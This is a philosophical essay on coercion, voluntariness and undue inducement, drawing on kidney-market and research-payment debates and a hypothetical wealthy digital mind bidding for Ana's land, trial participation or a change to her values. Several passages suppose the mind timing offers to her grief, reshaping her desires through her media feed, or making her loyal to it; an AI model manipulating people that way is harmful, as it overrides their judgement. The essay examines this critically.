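Colburn and Olsaretti disagree about whether moral reasons can make an alternative unacceptable. A strong swimmer who sees a baby drowning in a pond may feel that rescuing it is the only acceptable option. Colburn thinks it would be absurd to call the rescue non-voluntary, since the swimmer deserves praise for it, so he counts an alternative as unacceptable only if it would seriously harm the chooser or people whose welfare the chooser treats as their own. Olsaretti thinks the moral character of the options should count as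 well. With $10 million, Ana could save many strangers' lives, and she might conclude that it would be wrong to refuse. If moral reasons count, the size of the offer might then make her acceptance non-voluntary, even though she lives comfortably. Colburn's version seems better because it avoids this result.

### Which offers can a person in Ana's position refuse?

In *Which are the offers you can't refuse?*, O'Neill (2000) distrusts arguments that rely on examples like these. Philosophers propose definitions of coercion and test them on cases, but they don't agree about the cases. Liberals and socialists, for instance, have long disagreed about whether employers under capitalism coerce their workers. O'Neill thinks that appeals to what "we" would say only reveal different assumptions about who "we" are.

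The question in her title is more practical, and the answer depends on who receives the offer. A tenant a week from eviction may be unable to refuse terms that her landlord would easily reject. In Ana's case, the relevant facts include what she would live on next month if she refused and whether anyone depends on her.

But people in desperate positions sometimes refuse. Hunger strikers turn down food, and some robbery victims won't hand over their wallets. If one refusal shows that an offer can be refused, then almost every offer can be. It makes more sense to ask what an ordinary person in that position would lose by refusing. This question is close to Olsaretti's, but its answer depends more on the particular person. Living on savings for six months might be an acceptable alternative for Ana, but not if she has a son who needs expensive medicine.

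### What Ana is selling

The plot of land is the easiest of the three requests to judge. If comfortable Ana regrets selling it, she can buy another with the $10 million, so Feinberg's standard would be low. Her consent is probably voluntary enough even if she is overexcited when she signs. Frankfurt's worry would arise only in unusual cases, such as if she had promised her father never to sell, wanted to keep her word, and found that she couldn't.

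The trial needs more care because she could be hurt. Feinberg would want her to have understood the risks, and the money might make that harder. If she is destitute, she joins voluntarily under Colburn's version of the test if the $10 million would have persuaded her even had she been comfortable, and if it does in fact motivate her. If she would have refused when comfortable, she is joining only because she has no other way to live.

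The mind might pay Ana only if she completes the year. Pugh considers a real drug trial with a similar rule and argues that withholding money from people who drop out isn't a threat, because it just restates the original offer in negative terms. Still, Ana would lose $10 million if she left after eleven months. On Fuchs's view that is rational pressure, which doesn't by itself make her decision to stay involuntary. It would be different if she had become terrified of the treatment and wanted to leave, but couldn't bring herself to give up the money.

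The change in what Ana wants calls for the highest standard of voluntariness because it is permanent. Feinberg discusses someone who decides to start taking heroin, knowing that it is addictive and having enough money for a lifetime's supply. He thinks the choice could be voluntary, but only if the person has taken the danger to heart as well as knowing about it. Talking to advanced addicts might help with that. Ana could talk to people who had sold the same change, but they would judge it by the wants that somebody had paid them to acquire.

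Pugh argues that if a manipulator replaces the central parts of someone's character, the result is psychologically a new person, who may be perfectly autonomous. He regards this as a terrible harm, but to identity rather than autonomy. If the same is true of a sweeping change that Ana agrees to, a different person will spend the $10 million. Ana would have reason to accept only if she cared what happened to that person, or wanted the money to go to someone else.

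### When the mind knows her price

Suppose the mind can predict that $3 million is the least Ana would take for a year in the trial, and offers her exactly that. She then only just prefers joining to staying at home, so she has much weaker reasons to accept than she would at $10 million. Although tailoring the offer to her sounds sinister, it makes the offer easier to refuse, in the sense that refusing would be more reasonable. She loses nearly all the gain she could have made, which bears on whether the deal is fair, but she may still have agreed to it voluntarily.

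Prediction alone doesn't seem to take away her freedom either. A friend may know that she never turns down coffee. But the mind also acts on its predictions. Pugh discusses the philosopher Gideon Yaffe's argument that people can threaten our freedom in a way that natural hazards usually don't, because people track whether we comply. If a threat fails, the person making it can try a worse one, whereas a storm doesn't get stronger because a sailor holds out.

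A mind that raised its bid every time Ana said no would be tracking her in the same way. But, as Pugh argues, someone who makes a threat interferes with every option the victim has. A mind that only raises its bid, as a keen bidder at an auction does, still leaves Ana free to refuse and carry on as before.

But the mind might be predicting when Ana's resolve will fail, rather than what price she would willingly accept. Suppose she has firmly decided not to let it change what she wants for any amount of money. The mind works out that she will sign anyway for $40 million at two in the morning in the week after her father's funeral, and will regret it by breakfast. Her signature is poor evidence that she consents, because the mind has found a moment when her judgement won't control what she does.

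Philosophers disagree about whether Ana was less free because the mind chose the moment deliberately. Frankfurt thinks the source of pressure doesn't affect how freely a person acts. He imagines a man who takes the right-hand path at a fork because an avalanche would kill him on the left. For Frankfurt, the man is equally free whether the avalanche will happen naturally or someone is threatening to start it. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) surveys philosophers who think that being subject to another agent's will does significantly affect a person's freedom. Both sides could accept that Ana had lost control when she signed. A human buyer might honestly mistake her signature for a considered decision, but the mind foresaw that it wouldn't be one, so it lacks that excuse.

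### When the mind has shaped what she wants

A digital mind that can't find a weak moment might try to create a desire. Pugh compares two men whom thieves hypnotise into wanting to hand over their wallets. Simon acts on the new desire without thinking about it, although it conflicts with everything else he cares about. Rupert, who has long felt that his wealth is tainted, thinks about the new desire, finds that it fits his wish to help people in need, and decides to act on it. Pugh holds that Rupert acts autonomously and Simon doesn't, even though hypnosis caused both desires. Pugh allows that the thief may still have wronged Rupert by interfering with his mind.

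Suppose Ana has modest tastes, and the mind spends two years filling her news and entertainment with stories about yacht owners before offering her $10 million. If she wants a yacht by then, Pugh would ask whether that wish fits with her other values. Perhaps it does if she has always loved the sea.

Two years may be long enough to change the rest of what Ana values too, so a wish for a yacht might fit her other values because the mind had changed those values too. Pugh's point about new people covers only the extreme case, in which almost nothing of the old character survives. For smaller changes, it would help to know what Ana would have said before the two years began. A different answer wouldn't settle the matter, because people do change their minds for good reasons. But if the old Ana would have refused, and the mind caused the change in order to get a "yes", the mind should have to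 show that she could still say no.

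## Can an extra option leave people worse off?

Steiner's test for an offer assumes that someone who refuses is exactly as well off as if nobody had offered anything (b = n). That seems obviously true of Ana, who can turn down $10 million and carry on as before. If the assumption is sometimes false, a digital mind could harm people just by making them offers, even if everyone chooses freely and sensibly.

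### Why economists expect an added option to be harmless

In the standard economic model, people rank their options and take the best one. Suppose Ana values keeping her plot at 5. If the mind offers a deal she values at 8, she takes it and gains 3. If she values the deal at only 2, she refuses and still has her 5. So an extra option is worth whatever she would gain by taking it, and never less than zero. Koplin (2017), in *Can Options Make Us Worse Off?*, gives the everyday example that people are more likely to find an ice cream they enjoy when there are three flavours than when there is only one.

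A new option can harm someone who chooses badly. But the model's other assumptions are that choosing is no burden and that keeping the plot is still worth 5 after the offer arrives. Either assumption can be false, even for people who never make a mistake.

### Having to decide, and to answer for it

In his 1982 essay *Is more choice better than less?*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives examples of unwelcome options and mentions the effort of deciding as one drawback. Ana might spend months worrying about whether to let the mind change what she wants, and if she says no, she has lost those months for nothing. For most offers this burden is probably small. Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled 50 studies of "choice overload" in 2010 and found that having more options made almost no difference on average. But research on choice overload is mostly about shopping, which is a poor guide to how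 hard it is to decide whether to change one's own character.

The second drawback Dworkin identifies is responsibility. If Ana's brother needs an operation that she can't afford, that is bad luck, but if she has just refused $10 million, they may both think she let him down.

Options can also attract people who want to misuse them. In Dworkin's example, a cashier who works nights in a convenience store would rather not be able to open the safe, because robbers know he would open it at gunpoint. Similarly, if anyone in Ana's town could get $10 million by signing a form, a kidnapper could demand that money as ransom.

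### Losing the status quo as a default

David Velleman develops the point about responsibility in *Against the Right to Die* (1992, later revised), which argues against giving patients a legal right to euthanasia. Velleman assumes that patients never choose wrongly, so only those who would benefit from dying ask to die. He still thinks the right would harm many people, including some who never use it.

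Steiner starts with a dinner invitation. Before it arrives, the guest is absent from the host's table by default. Afterwards, the guest can accept or refuse, but can no longer just be absent. A guest may sensibly accept and still wish the invitation had never arrived. Such a guest prefers being left alone to accepting, and accepting to refusing, which Steiner writes as n > a > b. He gives the same order for a threat, yet nobody would call the invitation a threat, so the order alone can't be enough to make something a threat.

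A patient with a right to euthanasia can no longer stay alive by default. People hold each other responsible for what they choose, so friends and relatives could ask the patient to justify living. A very ill person may have little left to enjoy except other people's company and respect, and may fear losing those too if the answer doesn't satisfy them. Friends and relatives may also be paying for the patient's care or be worn out by it. Velleman thinks they needn't ask aloud, because the patient can guess what they feel. Dying might then be the patient's best choice, even though living on without having to justify it would have been better.

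Asking patients first whether they want the option doesn't help, because that question raises the same problem. Velleman compares the right to die with a right to duel in a society obsessed with honour. People can lose honour by refusing a duel only where duelling is possible. Koplin gives the example of Alexander Hamilton, a founder of the United States, who died in a duel he had accepted because refusing would have ended his political career.

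Velleman favours euthanasia in some cases, but would at most permit doctors to offer it, not require them to. He also accepts that some harmful options have to stay. Patients can end their lives by refusing treatment, and having that option may burden some of them in the same way, but nobody may treat them by force.

How far this applies to Ana depends on who knows about the offer and what they would think of a refusal. Most people would probably sympathise if she refused to let a machine change her deepest wishes, at least while few others have agreed to such a change. If everyone else on her street had accepted the same offer and lived in luxury, she might often have to explain her refusal. So such offers might at first do little harm to the people who refuse them, but a lot once many others have accepted.

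### The advantage of being unable to agree

In bargaining, an option can hurt the person who has it because the other side takes it into account. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, writes that "weakness is often strength, freedom may be freedom to capitulate". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller would accept $16,000 rather than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house at that price because he has made himself unable to pay more.

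Ana could use the same trick. Suppose the mind knows she would take $150,000 for her plot, which is worth billions to it. It could buy the plot with a final offer of $150,001. But if a family trust owned the plot and its rules forbade a sale below $5 million, the mind would have to pay $5 million or go without. Being free to accept the lower price would have cost Ana about $4.85 million.

Schelling warns that such commitments have to be visible to the other side, and that if both sides make them there may be no deal. He also thinks the advantage goes to whoever can point to many other negotiations that a concession would spoil. A mind bargaining with 10,000 people can say that if it paid Ana more, it would have to pay everyone more. Ana has only one plot to sell, so she can't make a similar argument.

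### Kidney sales and pressure on the poor

The debate over legalising kidney sales is perhaps the closest real case. Supporters of a market often argue that if poor people would choose to sell, a ban leaves them worse off by their own standards. Rippon (2014), in *Imposing options on people in poverty*, calls this the "Laissez-Choisir Argument" and thinks it rests on a mistake. Selling may be the best choice for someone who has the option, even if they would be better off without the option.

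In a 2010 blog post, *I Don't Care Too Much for Money, Money Can't Buy Me Lungs*, Rippon had explained how this could happen. Tenants who can't pay the rent may already have to sell their possessions or find more work. If kidney sales became normal, landlords could also criticise them for keeping both kidneys, which nobody can do at present. Thaysen and Sønderholm (2024), in *Organ Markets, Options, and an Over-Inclusiveness Objection*, point out that people can't normally declare bankruptcy and keep a Ferrari. In a legal market, a spare kidney would also be an asset, and a court or welfare office might expect its owner to sell it before asking for help.

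People can face this kind of pressure to sell almost anything they are allowed to sell, including their labour. Rippon replies that pressure to sell organs is especially bad for two reasons. First, removing a kidney has about a 1 in 3,000 risk of death, and a market would put nearly all the pressure to take that risk on poor people. Second, people have an unusually strong interest in being able to refuse intrusions into their bodies.

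Some evidence suggests that the pressure is real. Koplin reports that kidney sellers in Iran's legal market, and in black markets elsewhere, describe pressure or coercion from moneylenders, husbands and other relatives. Moneylenders also seem to offer worse terms when they expect that borrowers could "mortgage" a kidney. If so, even people who never sell a kidney would get worse loans because they have the option.

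Katja Grace, replying to Rippon's blog post, expects the opposite effect on credit. She argues that being able to sell something hurts borrowers when the debt falls due but helps them beforehand, because it gives others a reason to trust them. If the law banned people from selling their labour to pay the rent, landlords wouldn't let homes to them. Rippon answered that he needs only some options to be harmful, and that losing some trade could be worthwhile. Both effects might well occur, since a kidney could secure a loan for someone who would otherwise get none, and raise the interest for someone who would have got one anyway.

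Another reply is that hardly anyone in a regulated market would sell. About 35,000 people joined the American transplant waiting list in 2012, so even if each of them received a bought kidney, only about one American in 9,000 would sell one each year. Moneylenders would gain little by pressing people to sell if most would-be sellers were turned away. Koplin (2017), in *Choice, pressure and markets in kidneys*, defends Rippon's argument against this reply and thinks the usual proposals for regulation would do little to prevent the harm. *An Even Fairer Exchange*, a case for paying kidney donors in England, relies partly on the trained assessors who already interview every donor. An assessor might notice that a husband was bullying a donor into selling, but could do nothing about a welfare rule that treated kidneys as savings.

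Thaysen and Sønderholm object that Rippon's argument would rule out too much. They imagine Miguel, an unemployed man in Acapulco who could pick crops in California if the law let him. American crop workers have roughly a 1 in 4,800 chance of dying on the job each year, so two years of the work is riskier than donating a kidney. If Miguel could legally go, relatives and welfare officials might expect him to, and he would have to move his body more than 4,000 kilometres. Rippon's reasoning therefore implies that the United States benefits Miguel by keeping him out.

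Moving to California isn't much like surgery, so Rippon could resist the comparison. But Thaysen and Sønderholm seem right that much of the legal pressure comes from means-testing, which denies people help until they have used up whatever they could sell. A government could change that rule without banning anything, though moneylenders and relatives could still press people to sell.

### The people a ban would harm

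The main objection to Rippon is that a ban on kidney sales takes something valuable from people who would gain by selling. Radcliffe-Richards, in *Commentary by Janet Radcliffe-Richards on Simon Rippon*, calls his article probably the best defence of prohibition there is, but adds that nobody asked the people whom the ban affects most. There is no problem if a group decides to close an option to its own members, but rich and healthy people, who are the least tempted to sell a kidney, have imposed this ban on everyone else. Radcliffe-Richards thinks that any such ban should be provisional while people look for ways to get the benefits of exchange without the harm.

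Radcliffe-Richards considers the existing ban paternalistic. Velleman rejects that label for arguments like Rippon's, because their purpose is to stop people from harming others by making offers, not to save anyone from their own bad choices. Even if Velleman is right about the label, a ban is unfair to someone who would gain from selling and had no say in it.

This objection is stronger when the payment is $10 million. A ban would keep destitute Ana poor, so only severe pressure on other people could justify it. What the mind is buying also matters. Rippon's two reasons apply to the risky trial but hardly at all to the plot of land. They may apply even more to a permanent change in what someone wants, which is at least as intimate as an operation.

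### A hundred households

In Ana's case and in the kidney market, at least some people end up better off. But a set of offers can leave everyone worse off. Suppose a digital mind wants a town's land and offers each of its 100 households a deal to leave. After its own moving costs, each household values the deal at 10. Each departure makes every other household worse off by 0.2, including those that have already left. Households that stay lose neighbours and customers, while those that have left lose a home town they could visit and friends who all lived in one place.

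| Other households that accept | Result for a household that refuses | Result for a household that accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | -10 | 0 |
| 99 | -19.8 | -9.8 |

A household is better off by 10 if it accepts, whatever the others do. But its departure leaves each of the other 99 households worse off by 0.2, or 19.8 in total. If all 100 accept, each ends up with 10 - 99 × 0.2 = -9.8. If the mind had made no offers, they would all have stayed at zero. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Salib and Goldstein's model, but with 100 players.

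Every household can study the table beforehand and still rightly decide to accept. Each would leave even if all the others stayed, so nobody leaves only because the town has emptied. Every acceptance can therefore be voluntary and informed even though the offers together make everyone worse off.

Steiner's test classifies a single proposal differently from all of them together. If the other households' decisions are fixed, a household loses nothing by refusing, so the proposal it receives counts as an offer. For the whole set, n is 0, a is -9.8 and b is -19.8, which is again the order for a threat. The mind hasn't threatened anyone, and the losses come from the neighbours' free choices. But it can foresee those losses, so it can't use everybody's consent as an excuse.

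The households lose because the mind can pay them so little, not because it is too generous. If each deal were worth 25, they would all end up 5.2 ahead. But the mind doesn't need to pay that much, because they would all accept a deal worth just 1 and end up 18.8 behind. If they could bind themselves to leave together or not at all, as Schelling's buyer bound himself with a bet, they would turn down anything worth less than 19.8 each.

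This result depends on how much harm each departure does and who bears it. If each departure harmed the others by less than about 0.1, everyone would be better off. Everyone would also be better off if departures harmed only the households that stayed, since once everyone had left, each would keep the full 10. But in that case, a household that loved the town too much to leave could lose as much as 19.8 because its neighbours had accepted.

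Radcliffe-Richards's objection to bans has little force against a ban on all 100 offers, since every household would vote for the ban, even though each would accept its offer if the vote failed. The objection has more force if only one household gets an offer, because that household would gain 10 and the others would lose only 0.2 each. In a real town, some people would hardly miss their neighbours and would be better off even if everyone left, so a ban would deprive them of that gain.

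## When does a generous payment become an undue inducement?

An offer can lead Ana to accept a risk she ought to refuse, even if it threatens nobody and harms none of her neighbours. Research ethicists call this undue inducement, or undue influence. They have argued about it since around 1980, mostly over payments of no more than a few thousand dollars.

In January 2016, a drug trial in Rennes, France, put six men in hospital, and doctors pronounced one of them brain-dead. Each man had agreed to stay at the test site for two weeks, swallow the drug on ten consecutive days and give at least 40 blood samples for €1,900. Largent and Fernandez Lynch (2017), in *Paying Research Participants*, recall that the press widely reported the sum, as if the payment itself were a sign that the trial was unethical. It is hard to see why it would be, since a smaller payment wouldn't have made the drug any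 safer.

### What the research rules forbid

*The Belmont Report*, which a national commission issued in 1979, has strongly influenced American thinking on the subject. It holds that consent to research is valid only if free of coercion and undue influence. It defines coercion as an overt threat of harm, and undue influence as the offer of an "excessive, unwarranted, inappropriate or improper reward" to get someone to comply. It adds that an ordinary payment may become undue if the person is especially vulnerable.

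This leaves open how much is excessive and how the reward must affect the person. The commission thought it impossible to say precisely where justifiable persuasion ends and undue influence begins. One of its examples of undue influence is a threat to withdraw health services that someone is entitled to, which Wertheimer would call coercion.

The Common Rule, the main US federal regulation on human research, requires investigators to seek consent only in circumstances that "minimize the possibility of coercion or undue influence". It doesn't define either term or deal directly with payment, so institutional review boards, the committees that have to approve a study before it can recruit anyone, must interpret the terms and decide how they apply to payment.

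Guideline 13 of the 2016 *International Ethical Guidelines for Health-related Research Involving Humans*, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), lets researchers cover participants' expenses and compensate them for their time and inconvenience, but not pay so much that people join against their better judgement. Whether a payment is undue therefore depends on its effect on the person, so even a huge sum could be allowed if it didn't have that effect.

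### Emanuel's four conditions

The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel made the idea more exact. On his definition, which Largent and Fernandez Lynch set out, an undue inducement has to meet all of these conditions:

1. Someone offers a good that the person wants.
2. The offer is so large that it seems excessive or irresistible.
3. It leads the person to judge badly.
4. The bad judgement leads them to do something that carries a substantial risk of serious harm.

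A salary gets people to work on days they would rather stay at home, but it doesn't make them judge badly, so it isn't undue. In a shorter 2017 article, also called *Paying Research Participants*, Largent and Fernandez Lynch imagine a neighbour, Cate, who wants to stay indoors after a blizzard. Paying her to shovel snow is an ordinary inducement. But if she has a heart condition that would make shovelling lethal, a very large offer might unduly induce her to risk her life.

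*Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (Emanuel, 2004) argues that if a trial is otherwise ethical, no payment for joining it can be an undue inducement. A review board may approve a trial only if the risks are reasonable without counting the payment as a benefit. So the board has already found that a person could reasonably join for nothing. Money only adds a reason to join, and that can't make a reasonable choice unreasonable. If Cate is healthy and could sensibly shovel the drive for free, it can't be foolish of her to do it for $1,000.

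In Bioethics Today's *Unduly Induce Us, Please*, the bioethicist Stuart Rennie noted that if the size of the payment never matters in a sound study, as a later version of the argument implies, nothing in principle stops researchers from offering enormous sums to people in poor countries. Rennie thought tight budgets made this unlikely, but a digital mind with $10 trillion wouldn't have that constraint.

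The argument seems right, but it uses "reasonable" in a fairly weak sense. A board can approve a trial that offers participants no medical benefit if the knowledge is valuable enough to justify the risks, so it doesn't have to find that joining is good for the participant. Joining such a trial without pay is reasonable in the way that other public-spirited acts are.

The philosopher Joan McGregor rejects all of Emanuel's conditions except the first, calling the others unnecessary or too vague to use. McGregor would define undue inducements as coercive offers, made to people who have no other eligible choice. That may fairly describe destitute Ana's position, but it makes undue inducement just another name for coercion. It also leaves out comfortable people whose judgement fails when they are offered a very large sum.

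### People whom a review board can't foresee

A board judges risks for a whole group of possible participants. Largent and Fernandez Lynch think Emanuel claims too much here, because a trial that is reasonable for most people may be unreasonable for someone unusual. Suppose a trial carries a small risk of numbness in the fingers. Most people could live with that, but a concert pianist might lose a career. No board would exclude people by occupation, so the pianist could still enroll for the money. A devout Jehovah's Witness might likewise be drawn into a well-paid study that involves a blood transfusion.

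Even then, the pianist might be thinking clearly and decide that the money is worth the risk. An observer who sees only the signed agreement often can't tell a hard but sensible choice from a bad one. Largent and Fernandez Lynch conclude that undue inducement is possible but rare in approved research.

Payment can also tempt people to hide facts that would exclude them from a study. Ruth Macklin, who wrote some of the first articles on paying research subjects in the 1980s, warned that an undue inducement could lead people to lie about their medical history. Largent and Fernandez Lynch give two examples. Ashley hides her history of cancer to get the money. The trial drug could bring the cancer back, so she takes the risk that the board meant to spare her. Brian joins a weight-loss study without mentioning that he is already in another one. This spoils the data but puts him at no extra risk,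 so Emanuel's definition covers Ashley but not him. Largent and Fernandez Lynch count both as unduly influenced, partly because participants usually can't tell which rules are meant to protect them.

People lie for money, even small amounts. In *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (2019), Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues offered American adults $5, $10 or $20 for a one-minute survey. Some could take it only if they had recently had a flu vaccine, and others only if they hadn't. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no reason to lie, and estimated that between 10.5% and 22.8% of ineligible people lied to get in. Larger payments didn't produce more lying, which suggests that cutting a payment from $20 to $5 wouldn't make people more honest. But this result can't show how many people would lie for $10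 million, or when lying might kill them.

Macklin also looked for a sum above which a payment becomes undue, and found no single objective test. Emanuel can accept that, because on his view the harm doesn't come from the size of the payment.

### Acting against one's better judgement

Macklin's critics in the 1980s replied that an irresistible offer is one that a person wants more than any alternative, so accepting it is as free as a choice can be. Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, think this debate got stuck because one side saw an incentive as a trade and the other saw it as a use of power. They agree that a very poor person who joins a study for a large sum acts voluntarily, but so does a customs officer who takes a bribe, and that doesn't make the bribe acceptable. They suggest asking whether the money corrupts the person's judgement.

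On this view, too, the size of the payment doesn't matter in itself. Paying someone $1,000 to fill in a psychological questionnaire would be foolish but not unethical. Grant and Sugarman start to worry when one or more of these is true:

- the person depends on the researcher, as a student depends on a teacher;
- the risks are particularly high;
- the research is degrading;
- the person has a strong aversion to the study, and only a large payment would overcome it;
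- the aversion is a matter of principle.

Free sterilisation for anyone who wants it seems a harmless way to slow population growth. Large cash rewards for sterilisation are more troubling, because they are aimed at people who would otherwise refuse. A worse case comes from the Willowbrook State School in New York, where researchers gave hepatitis to children with intellectual disabilities. Parents who agreed could get their child a place in a residential unit that was otherwise hard to get. The parents' concern for their children gave them good reason to refuse, and the researchers used that same concern to get them to agree.

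Grant and Sugarman are also suspicious of large bonuses for finishing a painful study. Participants who can easily leave act as a check on the researchers' view of what is bearable, and a big enough bonus removes that check. Ana's trial has this problem if the mind pays her only at the end. Even if paying this way isn't a threat, the researchers could learn very little from her staying about how much she is suffering.

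Their point about aversion needs narrowing, because most payments exist to get people to do things they dislike. Someone who hates heights might gladly clean the windows of a skyscraper for $5,000 a day. If they have weighed the fear against the money and think the job is worth it, they are following their better judgement. They would be acting against it if they took the job while still thinking, even after taking the money into account, that they should refuse.

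A principle is different because it may rule out money as a reason. A believer who thinks it wrong to work on the sabbath doesn't think it becomes right at triple pay. An employer who knows this and keeps raising the pay is trying to get the believer to act against their conscience, which Grant and Sugarman call a form of bribery. They admit that researchers can't know the private scruples of everyone they approach. A digital mind that could predict Ana's lowest price might well know her scruples too, so it would have less of an excuse.

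Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, accept that good review deals with most of the danger to participants. But someone may badly want to stay out of a trial, perhaps because they distrust the researchers, and still be unable to turn down the money. Al and colleagues think this is wrong even if the trial is perfectly safe, because the person takes part against their will. Emanuel wouldn't count such a case as undue inducement, because it doesn't meet his fourth condition.

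One proposal divides payments into three kinds: reimbursement for expenses, compensation for time and burdens, and incentives, which are anything extra meant to persuade. It would limit incentives to about €100 until there is better evidence. It also suggests measuring how many participants regret joining or drop out, since people who feel that a decision wasn't really theirs are more likely to do either.

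The worry about large payments is real, but it is about people who can't refuse, like a gambler who takes a free bet after swearing to stop. Most people who accept a large payment probably do so because the money is a good reason to accept. Al and colleagues admit that research on how incentives affect voluntariness is lacking, so a limit as low as €100 would deny many people money they could sensibly accept to protect an unknown number who can't refuse.

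### Are review boards too worried about money?

Many boards keep payments low to be safe, a habit that Largent and Fernandez Lynch call payment conservatism. They think boards have misread their duty under the Common Rule, which asks them only to minimise the possibility of undue influence; no board can eliminate it. They suggest that a board that feels nervous about a payment in an ordinary study may really be unsure about the study's risks and should look at those again. Low payments can also be unfair to participants and cause trials to fail for lack of volunteers.

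The July 2025 open letter *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants* (Abadie, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case. Its 64 signatories, who include the economist Alvin Roth and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, argue that a ceiling on payment protects hardly anyone and pushes the risks of research onto poorer people, because they are still willing to join for less. They argue that a board that doubts volunteers understand a study should improve the consent process. They also quote Jerry Menikoff, who in 2022 headed the federal office that oversees the rules, as saying that payment "almost never" amounts to undue influence.

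Al and colleagues doubt that higher payments would spread the burden more evenly. Most healthy people who volunteer regularly are poor, and a larger payment might attract even more poor people before it attracted anyone rich. That could happen at $5,000, but at $10 million surgeons and lawyers would volunteer too.

The open letter is persuasive about the payments it discusses. But its evidence covers payments of up to several thousand dollars, and Ana's offer is over a thousand times larger. Emanuel's argument doesn't depend on the size of the payment, so it still holds at $10 million if someone has checked the risks properly.

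Scholars also disagree about whether research deserves special caution. Wertheimer observed that the public reacts with "a relative yawn" when coal miners and fishermen die at work, but with great intensity when a research volunteer does. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch note in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, a reply to Millum and Garnett among others, that research is safer than some other ways out of poverty, such as mining or joining the army. Al and colleagues answer that taking part in a trial differs from other work because it needs no skill and means letting other people do things to one's body, so consent should meet a higher standard. The lack of skill seems irrelevant, since unskilled workers can judge risks too. Their point about the body is better, and it applies even more strongly to a buyer who wants to alter Ana's mind.

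### Taking a risk for money can be sensible

Some ethicists would also forbid paying people for risk. Christine Grady wrote in 2001 that researchers shouldn't use large sums to make up for risk, because these can distort judgement and encourage lying. *Compensation for cures* disagrees in the case of challenge studies, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. It grants that money might sometimes lead people to discount a risk, but doubts that experts on a board know better than an informed volunteer which risks are worth taking. *Payment in challenge studies* likewise argues for paying these volunteers for risk.

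A simple calculation shows how much risk a person might sensibly accept. Economists often assume that the value of wealth to its owner rises with its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same, whether from $100,000 to $200,000 or from $5 million to $10 million. Suppose Ana has $100,000. Gaining $10 million would multiply her wealth by 101, and falling to $1,000 would divide it by 100. On a logarithmic scale, these changes are almost equal in size.

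Suppose a deal leaves her with $1,000 with probability *p*, and with $10.1 million otherwise. She is indifferent between taking and refusing it when

(1 − *p*) × ln 101 = *p* × ln 100

which makes *p* almost exactly one half. If her chance of falling to $1,000 were 40%, she could understand the deal perfectly, care about nothing but her own welfare, and accept.

| Payment if all goes well | Chance of falling to $1,000 at which Ana is indifferent |
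|---|---|
| $100,000 | 13% |
| $1 million | 34% |
| $10 million | 50% |
| $10 billion | 71% |

The same logic applies to an injury that, even with the money, would be as bad for her as falling to $1,000. So if Ana would refuse to join a dangerous trial for $100,000 but would join for $10 million, that doesn't show that the larger sum has clouded her judgement, because it may just be worth more to her.

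Poverty also affects how big a gamble is worth taking. If Ana has only $1,000, the same $10 million multiplies her wealth by about 10,000, and she could accept a two in three chance of losing 99% of what she has. A poor person who takes a bigger gamble than a rich one for the same prize may be judging just as well. The Belmont commission's remark about vulnerable people is sound if it means that some people are easier to mislead, but poverty alone doesn't make anyone judge badly.

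The formula can't be right at the extremes. It makes having nothing infinitely bad, so if Ana counted dying as having nothing, she would refuse even a one-in-a-billion chance of death, however much she was offered. Yet people risk death by driving to work for an ordinary wage. The exact percentages matter less than the general point that a large enough gain can justify a large risk.

No review board would let healthy volunteers face a 40% chance of disaster, however much they were paid. Emanuel relies on this protection, but because boards ignore payment, they also rule out some deals that a well-informed person would want. If a deal would be reasonable without payment, Ana can't make a serious mistake by accepting money for it, but if only the money makes it reasonable, she needs to have the odds right. At $10 million, a 40% chance of ruin is worth taking and a 60% chance isn't, and she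 might easily mistake one for the other.

### Who would check the risks for Ana?

Emanuel's argument depends on a third party having checked the risks first, and a private bargain may not have had such a check. The mind could offer Ana $10 million for something no board would approve, and nothing would then rule out his fourth condition.

If Ana is comfortable, selling the plot of land puts her at no serious risk, so on Emanuel's definition even $10 billion would not be an undue inducement. Grant and Sugarman would object only if she had a principled reason not to sell, such as a promise to her father.

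A board could review the trial, but its members would have to be independent of a mind that could pay each of them $10 million as easily as it could pay Ana. They might also have to rely on the mind's own account of a treatment that no human fully understands. Boards normally accept risks to healthy volunteers because the knowledge will help other people. If the trial only satisfies the mind's curiosity, Ana would have no public-spirited reason to join, and few people would take a serious risk for free to please a rich stranger. A board that ignored the payment would probably have to reject the trial. If the board counted the payment as a benefit, it would be judging whether $10 million is enough for the danger, as a safety regulator might for a risky job, and it could no longer use Emanuel's argument to show that the sum doesn't matter.

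The permanent change in what Ana wants is the hardest to check. Emanuel's test works well for some changes. If the mind offered to pay her to lose her craving for cigarettes, she would have good reason to agree even without the payment, so the payment couldn't make agreeing a mistake. But if the mind wants her to become loyal to it, or to stop caring about her home town, it is difficult to see why she would agree without being paid.

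A board would also have to decide what counts as harm. It can call a damaged liver a harm without knowing much about the patient, but whether it is bad to lose an interest in religion depends on what the person values. Special cases like the pianist are exceptions in a drug trial, but almost everyone is one when the product is a change of values. It also isn't clear whose values the board should use, since Ana would judge the result differently before and after the change.

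The calculation about wealth has the same problem. It assumes that Ana cares about money in the same way before and after the change, so that she can weigh the gain against the loss. If the change made her indifferent to money, or eager to give it all back to the mind, the $10 million might be worth nothing to her by the time she had it.

Regret and dropping out, the warning signs that Al and colleagues suggest, would be little help here. Someone who has been paid to undergo a permanent change can't drop out afterwards, and the change itself may prevent regret.

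## Do large payments make people judge risks badly?

On Emanuel's definition, an offer is an undue inducement only if it makes someone judge badly. That is a claim about psychology, so researchers can test it. It isn't enough to show that more people join a study when it pays more, because that is what the payment is for. Suppose Ana thinks the mind's trial has a 10% chance of injuring her seriously. If the mind raises its offer from $1 million to $10 million, she has a stronger reason to join but no reason to think the trial is safer. The money might be distorting her judgement if:

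- she starts to think the injury is less likely, or takes in less information about it;
- she stops caring how dangerous the trial is;
- she accepts, but would refuse the same payment once she knew more.

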